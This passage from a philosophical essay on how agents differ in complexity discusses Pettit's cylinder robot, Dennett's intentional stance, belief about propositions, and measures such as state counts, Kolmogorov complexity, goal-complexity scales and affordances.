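# Levels of agent complexity: representation, reasoning and planning

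## What an agent is and how one can be more complex than another

In the philosophy of mind and action, an agent is a system that has goals, represents its surroundings, and acts on its goals using those representations. People are agents, and on most accounts dogs are too. Some very simple machines may also be agents. Agents differ greatly in what they can represent and intend. A dog can want the food in its bowl, while a person can want to retrain as a nurse by the age of forty. Philosophers disagree about whether these differences are only a matter of degree, or whether at certain points an agent gains a capacity that no amount of the simpler ones could provide.

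Pacherie (2026) observes in *Agency* that philosophers have tended to take human intentional action as their model case, which makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency. It can help to start instead with a machine whose workings we fully understand and ask what it lacks.

### The cylinder robot

Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton University and the Australian National University, has used one such machine in several works, a small robot that scans a table top, finds cylinders lying on their sides and sets them upright. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023) describes a version in which the cylinders are glasses, cups and bottles. The robot's receptors scan them continually. When a bottle lies on its side, the robot moves to it on wheels, grasps it and levers it up, adjusting these movements to the bottle's size, shape, distance and direction.

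Pettit counts the robot as an agent, but not a sunflower that turns to face the sun, because the robot is more flexible. The sunflower adjusts to the angle of the sun and to little else, whereas the robot keeps pursuing its goal across situations that differ in more significant ways, and acts differently in each. Pettit does not specify exactly how much variation is enough, so the lower boundary of agency is somewhat vague.

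Flexibility of this sort requires representation. Some state of the robot has to change with the position of the bottle and then steer the wheels and the arm. Pettit leaves open what form this state takes. He is concerned with the pattern, described in terms that go back to David Hume, in which an agent reliably forms beliefs and reliably acts according to them to fulfil its desires. The robot can fail in belief, by registering a fallen bottle as upright in odd lighting, or in action, by knocking a glass at the table's edge to the floor. By rationality, Pettit means reliability in both belief and action under normal circumstances. An agent is rational in this sense if its attitudes fit the evidence, one another and its actions, whether or not it does anything to make them fit.

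O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, proposes stricter conditions for what she calls an intentional agent. It must be able to work around obstacles, revise its information rationally, have desires, and have some independence from the desires that biology or a designer gave it. The cylinder robot fails the last condition because it cannot set its one desire aside. O'Brien is strict because she thinks a category containing both bees and adult humans would support few interesting generalisations. That is a fair reason if one wants a theory of the category, but the wider sense is more useful for comparing simple agents with complex ones, since a narrow sense would exclude the simple agents by definition.

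### Propositions, and attitudes toward them

A proposition is a way things could be, such as the cylinder being upright, and it can be true or false. Philosophers usually identify propositions with what sentences express. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), the English "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. A propositional attitude is a mental state whose content is a proposition. Reports of such states have the form "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P a sentence that gives the content, as in "Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life". Someone else may have a different attitude to the same proposition, such as fear or doubt.

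The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* characterises attitudes partly by their direction of fit, which can differ between attitudes with the same content. A belief is supposed to match the world and should change if it doesn't, whereas a mismatch between a desire and the world calls for a change in the world. According to O'Brien, a desire represents a way things could be, and its function is to motivate behaviour that will bring this about.

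The robot has states of both sorts. Suppose someone tips over the bottle by the lamp. On the next scan, the robot's belief that the bottle is upright changes to a belief that it is on its side. Its desire that the bottle be upright does not change, so the robot uses its arm to stand the bottle up again.

### Whether the beliefs are really inside the machine

It is hard to say whether the robot literally "believes" and "wants" things. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict what an object will do. The physical stance uses the object's physical make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance, which is often quicker, assumes that the object will work as designed. It lets people predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether the clock runs on a spring or a battery, but it fails if the clock can't work as designed, for example because someone has pumped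 it full of liquid helium. The intentional stance treats the object as a rational agent. One works out which beliefs and desires the object ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires.

Dennett holds that a system is a believer in the full sense of the word if this strategy reliably predicts much of its behaviour. The obvious objection is that this makes everything a believer, even a lectern. If we suppose that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett replies that the strategy adds no predictive power here, because we already knew that the lectern would do nothing and chose the beliefs and desires to suit.

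Dennett credits Robert Nozick with a harder objection. If Martians were so clever that they could predict people from physics alone, as an engineer can predict a thermostat, then people might not be believers from the Martian point of view. Dennett thinks the Martians would miss something objective. A stockbroker could order 500 shares using countless different movements of finger and vocal cord, all with the same effect on the market, and we can only pick out what those movements have in common by talking about beliefs and desires. He therefore considers himself a mild realist. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is a matter of fact. In some cases, such as self-deception, there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs a person has.

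Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, adds the condition that talk of belief is justified when it unifies behaviour that no single mechanism unifies. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sensory cues, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly that range of behaviour. In a thermostat, one mechanism explains the whole range, so talk of its beliefs adds little. The cylinder robot is hard to classify by this test because its movements vary a good deal, but one fairly short program may produce them all.

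Other philosophers, called representationalists, hold that believing a proposition means, in the central cases, having a mental representation with that content, which plays the right role in inference and action. Jerry Fodor took these representations to be sentences in an innate language of thought. Fred Dretske started with simpler systems, whose function is to track some feature of the world. Certain marine bacteria contain magnets that guide them toward deep water and away from toxic oxygen, and on his view the magnets represent the direction of a safe environment. He denied that the bacteria have beliefs, because he thought belief requires many such systems working together, acquired partly through associative learning. He regarded the dispute over how rich this arrangement must be as one about terminology.

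Dispositionalists think that an agent's inner structure matters only because it supports a pattern of behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien of unknown constitution who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even if we have no idea what goes on inside him. The standard difficulty for this view is that a belief leads to particular behaviour only in combination with other beliefs and desires. Someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry and believe that umbrellas help. Eric Schwitzgebel, who defends dispositionalism, writes in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) that representationalism is probably the dominant view in recent academic philosophy.

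We can compare agents without settling this dispute. Anyone who finds "believes" too strong a word for the robot can substitute "has a state that works like a belief". But the dispute returns in a different form at higher levels. If a philosopher claims that people have a kind of belief that robots lack, we can ask whether the difference lies in something inside people or in a pattern in their behavior.

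### How the robot could grow

The simplest way to make the robot more complex is to give it more objects, properties and goals. It could recognise plates and colours, and sort the glasses by height as well as righting them. Dennett describes this kind of growth for the thermostat, which has at most half a dozen beliefs. He thinks even that description is too generous, because the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. All it can really believe is that something or other is too F or too G. The thermostat becomes more complex if it gains an eye that can pick out shivering occupants, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs unaltered, until for practical purposes only one interpretation of its states remains. The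 added connections therefore give the device more beliefs and also make it clearer what each belief is about.

An agent's complexity also depends on how its representations are built. A robot with a separate, unstructured state for each fact it can register would need a new state for each new fact. If its states instead have parts that it can recombine, a robot that can represent the cup as left of the bottle can also represent the bottle as left of the cup. Fodor called this feature of human thought systematicity, and argued from it that the mind has a language-like structure. Others reply that maps are systematic too, so systematicity doesn't require a language-like structure.

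An agent can also become more complex by gaining new kinds of state. O'Brien imagines a bee in which registering nectar directly triggers flight toward it, with no desire in between. This bee will keep flying at the nectar however much evidence it has of a barrier that it cannot pass. A bee with a desire for the nectar can stop, because the desire weakens when the evidence shows that the nectar is out of reach. The cylinder robot already has desires, but it acts only on what it finds on the table now. It lacks future-directed intentions, so it cannot decide at noon to right the far bottles in the evening and then treat the matter as settled unless something reopens it. Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, argues that such intentions are neither beliefs nor desires, and that the plans people build from them mark a further step in agency.

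Lastly, the robot could acquire states about its own attitudes or about their contents. It might believe that it believes the bottle is upright, which is a belief about the robot itself. Or it might believe that "the bottle is upright" and "the bottle is on its side" cannot both be true, which is a belief about two propositions rather than the robot.

### Beliefs with propositional content and beliefs about propositions

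Every belief in the ordinary sense has a proposition as its content, but only some beliefs are about propositions. The robot's belief that the bottle is upright is about the bottle and ascribes uprightness to it. A belief about a proposition ascribes a property to the proposition itself, such as being true or being inconsistent with another proposition. Pettit calls these beliefs meta-propositional.

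| Belief | What it is about | Does the robot have it? |
|---|---|---|
| The bottle is upright | The bottle | Yes |
| I believe that the bottle is upright | The believer | No |
| It is true that the bottle is upright, where this ascribes truth to a proposition | A proposition | No |
| That the bottle is upright is inconsistent with its being on its side | Two propositions | No |

The robot has no notion of truth, but it takes the bottle to be upright in the sense that it leaves the bottle alone, and this is enough for a simple belief. Common definitions make the distinction between having a belief and having a notion of truth easy to miss. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. Taken strictly, that might suggest that a believer must have a view about whether a proposition is true, and so some notion of truth.

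Consistent beliefs also don't show that an agent has beliefs about consistency. The robot never believes that one bottle is both upright and on its side, because each new scan overwrites the last. Its beliefs about the bottle's position are therefore consistent, but it has no belief that the two propositions are inconsistent. It doesn't need one, because its designer has ensured that it won't believe both. Pettit calls this "robotic rationality" in *Lecture 2. Minds that speak control their thought by reasoning* (2019). An agent that believes that p, and that if p then q, may come to believe that q without the linking belief that people express with the word "so". For example, if the robot believes that a bottle is on its side, and that a bottle on its side will roll, it may rationally come to believe that the bottle will roll.

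People also think like this much of the time, but not always. In an old riddle, a man with no brothers or sisters says of another man, "That man's father is my father's son." Someone who solves it comes to believe that the other man is the speaker's son. They also believe that this follows from what the speaker said, which is the kind of belief the robot lacks. Pettit argues that reasoning, as opposed to mere rationality, depends on beliefs of this kind.

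### Degree, dimension and level

Some differences between agents are a matter of degree. A robot that recognises five hundred shapes may be otherwise identical to one that recognises five. Agents can also differ along several dimensions that vary independently. One robot might see extremely well but have a single fixed goal, while another sees poorly but can keep a commitment for a week. Neither is more complex overall until someone decides how much weight to give sight and commitment, which makes it difficult to put the complexity of agents on a numerical scale.

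A level is a capacity that lets an agent do a kind of thing that no increase in its simpler capacities would let it do. Two agents can therefore differ in what they can do without differing in level. A robot too weak to lift a full wine bottle needs only a stronger motor, so it differs from a robot that can lift the bottle only in degree. If beliefs about propositions mark a level, however, then a robot that cannot represent propositions will never ask whether two of its beliefs can both be true, no matter how many objects and properties it can represent. One can resist a claim like this by showing that enough of the simpler capacity would suffice, or by denying that the supposed new activity is really of a new kind. A level can also add a new way for agents to differ in degree. Once an agent can make plans, its plans can vary in how detailed they are and how far ahead they reach.

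Sorting agents into kinds does not by itself show that they belong to different levels. O'Brien contrasts a cat that stops stalking a pigeon when a dog appears with a child who reaches for an apple, sees her friend frown, and leaves it because she thinks taking it would be wrong. O'Brien imagines the cat as simply afraid, whereas the child treats something as a reason and makes a decision. O'Brien keeps both in one category and suggests that the capacities to recognise reasons and to decide could mark sub-kinds within it. It would take a separate argument to settle whether a creature that merely had more of what the cat has could have the child's capacities.

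Pettit and Bratman each propose a distinct level of agent complexity. Pettit's is defined by beliefs about propositions, which he has since tied closely to conversation in his book *When Minds Converse* (2024). O'Madagain's review, *Philip Pettit, When Minds Converse* (2026), treats the book as a thought experiment about what the ability to converse would add to a mind, and Pettit answers several critics in *Reply to commentators on When minds converse* (2026). Bratman's level is defined by plans for the future in which broad ends contain narrower means, many still to be filled in. Dennett's thermostat lends appeal to the opposing view that small additions can lead from the simplest agent to the most complex with no break along the way. There may also be real breaks but no single order among them. These views differ on whether an agent can reason without beliefs about propositions, whether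 it can plan without intentions as a separate kind of state, and whether either capacity depends on the other.

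## Measuring the complexity of an agent

No single number is likely to capture how complex an agent is, but a number can still help compare particular agents. Philosophers, computer scientists and roboticists have proposed various measures. Most concern the agent's internals, such as how many different things it can believe. A rival approach starts with what the agent can do in its surroundings.

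### Counting belief states

The simplest measure is the number of overall belief states an agent could be in. Suppose the robot's table holds three cylinders, and the robot always believes each one is either upright or fallen. It then has 2^3 = 8 possible belief states. Researchers often express this number in bits by taking its logarithm to base 2, so eight states amount to three bits. If the robot can also suspend judgment about a cylinder, perhaps because a box blocks its view, it has three options for each cylinder and 3^3 = 27 possible states, or about 4.75 bits.

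Even with the same table and cylinders, the number of possible belief states depends on which forms of belief we allow. A robot with 27 states treats each cylinder separately, so it cannot believe that exactly one of the three has fallen without also believing which one. An agent with more flexible beliefs could rule out any combination of the eight possible arrangements, and we could describe its belief state as the set of arrangements it still considers possible. There are 2^8 − 1 = 255 such sets, excluding the empty set, which would rule out everything. If the agent also assigns probabilities to the arrangements, it has infinitely many possible states unless we limit its precision.

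Counting states works best for agents of the same design. A robot that watches four cylinders has 16 states, compared with 8 for a robot that watches three, and the higher count reflects the extra cylinder. When designs differ, the count can depend mostly on how finely each agent measures. For example, a robot might record the tilt of each of three cylinders to a tenth of a degree, but use these readings only to decide whether a cylinder has fallen. With 3,600 possible readings per cylinder, it has about 47 billion states, or 35 bits. A robot that registers thirty cylinders only as upright or fallen has 30 bits, even though it tracks ten times as many cylinders. We could fix this example by counting only differences that affect what the robot does, but then we would need to know which differences those are.

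A similar problem arises with bodies, because the number of postures we count depends on how we describe the body. *Counts of mechanical, external configurations compared to computational, internal configurations* (LaViers, 2019) multiplies the number of positions that each joint of a robot or animal can take, and converts the result to bits. The small humanoid robot NAO, leaving out its lights, came to 218 bits. LaViers also applied the method to *C. elegans*, a microscopic worm with 302 neurons. If we describe the worm's body by 100 angles, each with 30 distinguishable values, its postures come to 491 bits, more than twice NAO's total. But researchers who filmed the worms on laboratory agar found that combinations of four basic postures account for 95 percent of what they observed, and a count based on those four gives only 23 bits, far below NAO's total.

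LaViers wanted to measure how much a body can express through its posture, not how much of an agent it is. The water cannons of the Bellagio fountains in Las Vegas have 4,429 bits by her measure, about twenty times as many as the humanoid, but the fountains have no goals of their own. She also notes that a raw count overstates the variety in a system whose parts move together. If someone glued the robot's three cylinders to a single board, the robot would still have eight possible belief states (three bits) but would only ever need two of those states.

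### Expressive power

Two agents with the same number of states may represent them very differently. *Dimensions of Complexity of Intelligent Agents* (Poole and Mackworth, 2006) distinguishes agents that reason in terms of states, features or relations. An agent that reasons in terms of states has a separate label for each way the world could be. This is enough for a thermostat. *Agent Design Space*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, gives the thermostat two belief states, off and heating, and lets the room be cold, comfortable or hot. There are only six combinations, so a designer can write down what to do in each.

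An agent that reasons in terms of features describes each state by a list of values, such as whether each bottle is upright and whether the lamp is on. Thirty yes/no features can distinguish 2^30 states, more than a billion, but the agent needs only thirty representations. The number of possible states is often smaller because features depend on one another; for example, the lamp can't be on if the power is off.

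Relations make representations even more compact. An agent that can represent 100 individuals and one two-place relation, such as touching, can form 100 × 100 = 10,000 propositions, which could in principle distinguish 2^10,000 states. It can also state a rule once and apply it to any individual. In Poole and Mackworth's example, a program that enrols students in courses can have one rule about which grades count as a pass, instead of a separate rule for every student and course. The same rule will cover students who have not yet arrived. An agent that deals with an unlimited number of individuals must reason this way, because nobody could list all the features in advance.

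In a finite world, an agent could in theory manage with states alone, but the lists soon become too long to be practical. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels, so there are 2^784 possible images, a number with 237 digits. No machine could store an answer for each one, and programs that recognise handwritten digits work with features such as line segments instead. Poole and Mackworth think a compact representation indicates understanding, because an agent can only have one if it has captured some regularity in its domain. Expressive power is therefore a better guide than a raw count for comparing an agent that has found a pattern with one that has memorised a list.

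But an agent can have an expressive language and do very little with it. Even if the enrolment program only applies one rule about grades, it reasons about individuals and relations, so by this measure it is more complex than a robot that uses only features but has learned to walk over rubble. Many agents also have no single place on the scale. An earlier edition of the textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes a delivery robot whose balance module needs only a few states. The module that decides which parcels to deliver first has to reason about people, packages, rooms and the relations between them. A higher-level module that organises the robot's day may need just three states (busy, available and recharging).

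To have beliefs about propositions, an agent must be able to treat propositions themselves as things that can stand in relations. A language that only describes relations between objects does not allow this, even if it is rich.

### Description length and the random lookup table

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, in some fixed programming language. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. This is because there are 2^N strings of N bits but fewer than 2^(N−10) programs shorter than N − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits. Using a different programming language would change the complexity of any string by at most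 a fixed amount. No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, but compressing a string gives an upper limit on its complexity.

To apply this to an agent, we can write its behaviour as a table that lists an action for every possible input, and ask for the shortest program that generates the table. This avoids some of the trouble with counting states. Measuring tilt to a tenth of a degree adds almost nothing to the robot's complexity, because "ignore small differences in tilt" is a short instruction. The measure also gives sensible results for two robots that follow explicit rules when one has all the other's rules plus some useful ones.

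Measuring complexity by the length of the shortest description gives misleading results when behaviour is random. Suppose a robot has twenty yes/no sensors and can turn left or right. A table that lists its turn for each combination of sensor readings has 2^20 = 1,048,576 rows. If someone fills in every row by tossing a coin, the shortest description of the table will almost certainly be about a million bits long. A second robot has the same sensors but uses model-based planning, which means that it simulates the likely results of several series of actions in an internal model and chooses the best. It might, for example, turn toward the bottle it can reach soonest. If its program takes up 10,000 bytes, the complexity of its behaviour is at most about 80,000 bits. The robot with the random table scores roughly thirteen times as high, even though it turns aimlessly.

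Tables that are not random raise a related problem. Suppose an engineer runs the planning program on all 1,048,576 inputs, stores the answers in a table, and installs the table in another robot. The two robots now behave identically, so their behaviour has the same Kolmogorov complexity. To distinguish a robot that plans from one that looks up the results of planning, we have to measure the mechanism as well as the behaviour. But if we measure the mechanism by its size, the robot with the table again rates as more complex.

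Some measures are meant to stop random objects from scoring highly. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth, which is roughly the time that the shortest program, or one almost as short, takes to produce an object. A random table is shallow because its shortest program contains the table and copies it out. The planner's table is deeper because a short program can only produce it by running a search for every row. Logical depth therefore ranks the planner above the random table, but it would do the same for any short program that runs for a long time, including one whose calculations have nothing to do with bottles.

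Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd suggested a different repair in 1996, called effective complexity. It measures the length of the description of an object's regularities and leaves out whatever is random. The random table scores almost nothing, because "every row is a coin toss" describes all its regularity, but the compact planner scores low too, since its whole description is short. A robot with a huge collection of unconnected rules of thumb would score higher than the planner even if it was worse at everything. Someone also has to decide what counts as a regularity and what counts as noise. For an agent, it would be natural to decide this based on its goals, but neither repair includes any notion of a goal.

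### Reading beliefs and goals off behaviour

We might try to distinguish the planner from the random table by showing that only the planner's behaviour makes sense given some set of beliefs and goals. This would apply Dennett's intentional stance, which *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) examines mathematically.

They imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any series of inputs, and wants to treat it as an agent. The theorist makes up an environment for the system and a definition of success. If the system's behaviour gives it the best chance of succeeding at least once in this imagined environment, the theorist can, without contradiction, describe it as a rational agent that believes it is in that environment and wants to succeed. The environment doesn't have to resemble the system's real surroundings, because the system might have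 false beliefs.

McGregor and colleagues show that every system has at least one interpretation of this kind. Some interpretations are trivial, because any behaviour is optimal if success is equally likely whatever the system does. We might therefore require an environment in which the system's behaviour is the only optimal one. They prove that every deterministic system also meets this stricter condition, because the theorist can imagine an environment in which any departure from the system's actual behaviour would make success impossible. Only systems that act partly at random fail the condition, because mixing several courses of action can be optimal only if each of them would be optimal alone.

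The random lookup table is deterministic because, once coin tosses have fixed its contents, it always responds the same way to the same input. A theorist can therefore describe it as a perfectly rational agent with the strange belief that it can get what it wants only by turning left at one particular row, right at the next, and so on through the million rows. In general, many quite different interpretations fit the same system.

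Even when an interpretation is less far-fetched, the beliefs it attributes to the agent can depend on the agent's goal. Suppose an agent has a 90 percent chance of succeeding on its first move, but its sensors can't tell it whether it did. Action A would bring a second success if the first move succeeded, while action B would bring a first success if it failed. Since the agent only needs to succeed once, it should choose B. It then behaves like an agent that is certain it failed, although the evidence suggests that it probably succeeded. McGregor and colleagues call this way of updating beliefs value-laden filtering, because it combines the evidence with the assumption that the agent has not yet reached its goal.

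None of this refutes Dennett, who requires that talk of beliefs and desires improve our predictions. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rank interpretations by how useful or natural they are, and they suspect that a solution will have to account for agents' limited memory and computing power. Description length might also help. An interpretation of the random table has to specify what the agent believes about every row, so it is no shorter than the table. The interpretation "It wants the bottles upright and believes what its camera shows" is much shorter than a table of the cylinder robot's movements and correctly predicts most of them. We could therefore call a system more of an agent the more its description shortens when written in terms of beliefs and goals. However, the reduction would depend on the language in which we wrote the beliefs and goals, and this choice matters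 a great deal for short descriptions.

The formalism also treats beliefs that are true in exactly the same circumstances as one belief. Someone can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, but the formalism can't distinguish the two beliefs. McGregor and colleagues claim only that a system behaves consistently with certain beliefs, not that it reasons about them. This limitation matters for the question of levels because an agent that works out what follows from its beliefs may get exactly the same interpretation as one whose designer built in the right responses.

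### Beliefs about beliefs

In a 1983 paper on animal behaviour, Dennett proposed another way to grade agents. A first-order intentional system has beliefs and desires, but none about beliefs and desires. A second-order system also has beliefs or desires about beliefs and desires, whether its own or someone else's. Each further order adds another level of nesting.

Dennett applied the scale to vervet monkeys, which have a special alarm call for leopards. A monkey that gives this call might want the others to run into the trees, which would make it a first-order system. It might want them to believe that a leopard is nearby, which would make it second-order, or to believe that it wants them to run into the trees, which would make it third-order. In a zero-order explanation, the sight of a leopard simply causes a kind of anxiety that sets off the call. These explanations lead to different predictions.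 For instance, a monkey that wants to change what others believe has no reason to call when nobody is there to hear it. Dennett thought that people can keep track of only about five or six orders.

The same idea can also apply to an agent's attitudes toward itself. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes a view of agency that it traces to Harry Frankfurt and Charles Taylor. A dog may simply eat when it is hungry, but a person can ask why they eat under stress, wish they didn't, and adopt a policy of eating more carefully.

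Orders of intentionality suit cases of deception and teaching, where success depends on what someone else believes, but they are a poor guide to how difficult an agent's thinking is. A child who wonders whether her brother knows about a surprise party has a second-order thought, while a mathematician who wonders whether there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two has only a first-order thought, because it is about numbers. A programmer can also easily write a program that stores "Ann believes that Bob believes that Carl believes" to any depth. Dennett can reply that the program is not a high-order system unless we need to attribute these beliefs to it to predict what it will do, but this makes it harder to determine an agent's order from its internal records.

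Reaching a high order does not guarantee that an agent has beliefs about propositions, either. In principle, it could have third-order beliefs about its companions without considering whether two propositions can both be true.

### Levels of goal complexity

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose scales for rating AI agents on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They do not require agents to have mental states like ours. They hope the scales will help governments and developers choose suitable safeguards. The goal complexity scale runs from GC.0 to GC.5. The right-hand column of the table adds an example for each level, using more and less capable versions of a robot that looks after tables.

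| Level | What the agent can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| GC.0 | It pursues no goal, and so is not an agent | A table |
| GC.1 | Pursue one goal fairly directly | Right a bottle within reach |
| GC.2 | Pursue one goal through a more complex series of actions | Move a plate and a chair to get to the bottle |
| GC.3 | Divide a complex goal into subgoals and pursue them fairly directly | Clear a table by removing first the glasses, then the plates |
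| GC.4 | Balance and order many subgoals, some of them hard in themselves | Prepare forty tables before the guests arrive, with too few clean glasses |
| GC.5 | Do all of this, generate new goals without a fixed limit, and interpret vague instructions | Work out what to do when told to make the evening a success |

On this account, a goal is more complex when the agent has many options at each step, has to do several things in parallel, or has to trade objectives off against each other. A search drone, for example, has to cover as much ground as possible while saving energy and avoiding hazards. Constraints such as "do this without letting that happen" also add complexity.

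Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using plan length, relative to what people need for similar tasks, as a rough numerical substitute for the levels. It is easier to measure, but it can be misleading. A robot that rights a thousand bottles carries out a longer plan than one that rights ten, but its goal is no more complex. Choosing the right interest rate for a country, one of their examples of a complex goal, ends with the choice of a single number.

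They also link the levels to classes of problem in computer science. They associate GC.1 with P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size, and GC.3 and GC.4 with NP, the class in which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. But every problem in P is also in NP, so these classes cannot separate the levels. The classes also describe how difficulty grows across a family of problems, so they are little help in judging the difficulty of any one goal.

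GC.2 differs from GC.1 only in requiring a longer or more intricate series of actions, so the two do not seem to be levels in the sense of new capacities. GC.3 is a better candidate because it involves dividing goals into subgoals, which can greatly reduce the number of options an agent must consider. But Bratman's argument for a level of planning agents also depends on the agent's commitment to its plans, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not require such commitment.

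Other graded scales also produce odd rankings. Poole and Mackworth also classify agents by planning horizon, or how far ahead they look. Some agents do not plan at all, some look a fixed number of steps ahead, some look ahead until they reach a destination, and some plan to go on forever. The module that keeps a legged robot from falling over belongs in the last group, above a traveller working out how to get to an overseas conference. *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) relates the degree of agency to the number and depth of hierarchical structures inside the agent. That would explain why a dog is more of an agent than a thermostat. But as with any count of internal parts, we need evidence that the extra layers contribute to what the agent does.

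### Comparing agents by what they can do

In *Understanding Agent Complexity Through Affordances*, Baker and Roberts (2025) compare agents by the range of affordances they can exploit. They do not look for complexity in cognition alone because, as they point out, complex behaviour comes from the interplay of an agent's body, environment and cognition.

The psychologist James Gibson introduced the term affordance for an opportunity for action that an environment offers to a particular agent. *Computational models of affordance for robotics*, an editorial by Renaudo, Zech and colleagues (2022), gives the example of a coffee mug. People can pour water into it and drink from it, a mouse can hide behind it, and an insect can land on it. The mug offers each of them something different because their bodies and abilities differ.

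Baker and Roberts distinguish cognitive and behavioural dimensions of affordances. For example, the cylinder robot can't right a fallen wine bottle if its gripper is too small, even if it recognises that the bottle has fallen. If it has a larger gripper but mistakes wine bottles for table legs, it will miss the same opportunity for a cognitive reason. Improving either dimension can let the robot exploit more affordances, and an agent often needs both improvements.

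This approach handles several of the earlier problem cases well. The Bellagio fountains have a vast number of configurations, but no goals that an opportunity could serve. The random lookup table has a long description, but it rights a bottle only by luck. The robot that measures tilt to a tenth of a degree can do no more than a robot with cruder sensors, unless it finds a use for the extra precision.

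Kasirzadeh and Gabriel discuss a measure called empowerment, which is an agent's capacity to influence its own future sensory inputs through its actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. A robot that can only watch has an empowerment close to zero. A robot in a room with a thousand light switches could have a lot of influence over what it sees, even if none of its goals involved light. Empowerment therefore differs from affordances, which are opportunities for purposeful action.

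Baker and Roberts test their approach with a detailed comparison of *C. elegans* and RHex, a robot that runs on six springy legs, each driven by a single motor. Comparing internal parts would be awkward, since the worm has 302 neurons and the robot has a computer with a vast number of transistors. Affordances provide a basis for comparison because the two could share some, such as ground that both can cross, and differ in others. The worm can follow chemical traces to the bacteria it eats and push through gaps between grains of soil. RHex can do neither, but it can run over broken ground and climb stairs, which offer no comparable affordances to a worm a millimetre long.

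Comparisons like this sometimes have no answer, and Baker and Roberts regard it as a merit of their approach that it explains why. If one agent can exploit every affordance that another can, and some more, it has the wider range. But if each can exploit affordances that the other can't, we would have to decide how much climbing stairs is worth compared with finding bacteria, and there may be no fact that settles this. An agent can also be ahead in the cognitive dimension and behind in the behavioural one, which makes it hard to rank a paralysed person who can plan a military campaign against an athlete who can't plan a week ahead.

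Counting affordances has the same problem as counting belief states. *Building Affordance Relations for Robotic Agents* (2021) describes a formalism in which an affordance relates an effect to a pair consisting of an entity and a behaviour, so righting a bottle would be (upright, (bottle, lever)). The number of affordances then depends on how finely we divide up entities, behaviours and effects. If bottles of different colours are different entities, the cylinder robot gains affordances with each new colour of bottle. Affordances are also hard to add up because, according to *Higher order affordances*, many and perhaps most of them emerge from relations among other affordances and are not simply their sum. For example, a stick that an ape can hold and a box that it can stand on may together let it reach fruit that neither would let it reach alone.

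### The same affordances with different internal states

A more serious objection is that two agents could exploit the same affordances in very different ways. The robot that plans and the robot that looks up stored plans do the same things on the same table. If we measure complexity only by the range of affordances, they are equally complex, although only the first simulates the results of its actions. Someone who thinks of complexity as a feature of the mind will say this leaves out what we wanted to measure.

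Research on legged robots suggests that the objection applies to real machines. Roberts, Koditschek and Miracchi (2020), in *Examples of Gibsonian Affordances in Legged Robotics Research*, use six examples to argue that robots can exploit affordances effectively without explicit internal models. A reactive controller may cross terrain without a model of the ground, sensing only the few quantities it needs to adjust its movements, while another controller might use such a model to cross the same terrain. *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* reports experiments with a simulated six-legged walking machine whose legs move in two groups of three, and notes that this gait can be implemented efficiently in various ways. A body with the right shape and springs can replace much of the computation that a controller would otherwise have to do.

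Baker and Roberts could accept that the two robots are equally complex as agents and say that they differ only in how they work. That is reasonable if we want to know what an agent can do, as an engineer or an ecologist often does. It doesn't help us decide whether beliefs about propositions or plans for the future mark a new level, since saying that an agent has either describes how it thinks as well as what it achieves.

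They could also reply that different internal states will lead to different affordances across a wide enough range of situations. The robot with stored plans fails when it meets a kind of obstacle that the engineer did not foresee, while the robot with a model may be able to work out a new route. Langer and Ay give this idea some support. They observe that simulated agents have to understand the relevant dynamics of their environment to interact well with it, so a more complex controller can improve the interaction between body and environment. Someone could always extend the table to cover the new obstacle, but the table would soon become too large to store, like the list of answers for every 28-by-28 image. So a table can match a flexible planner in every situation only in a very simple world or in a thought experiment. A cleverly designed reactive controller is a harder case, because it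 can be small and still cope with a wide variety of terrain.

Another possible reply is that the two robots differ in the cognitive dimension even when they do the same things. This may be true if the dimension covers how an agent detects and selects opportunities, but then we have to say what makes one way of selecting them more complex than another, and we face the earlier problems with states and description length again. If the dimension covers only which opportunities an agent succeeds in selecting, the two robots are still equal.

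Some affordances may be mental. The philosopher Tom McClelland has proposed that people are sensitive to opportunities for mental actions such as attending, imagining and calculating, as well as for bodily actions such as walking and eating. If we include these, a robot that can consider whether two of its beliefs are consistent has an affordance that other robots lack, even if they all set the same bottles upright. However, an observer can't always tell from a robot's behavior whether it calculated an answer or looked it up, so listing its mental affordances would require finding out what is going on inside it.

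## The case that beliefs about propositions mark a level

Many agents have beliefs and desires that fit together well, but Pettit thinks only agents with beliefs about propositions can deliberately make them fit better. He proposes that this ability marks a separate level. He argued for this view in a 2007 paper, *Rationality, Reasoning and Group Agency*, and has since developed it in lectures and a book.

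### Three standards of rationality

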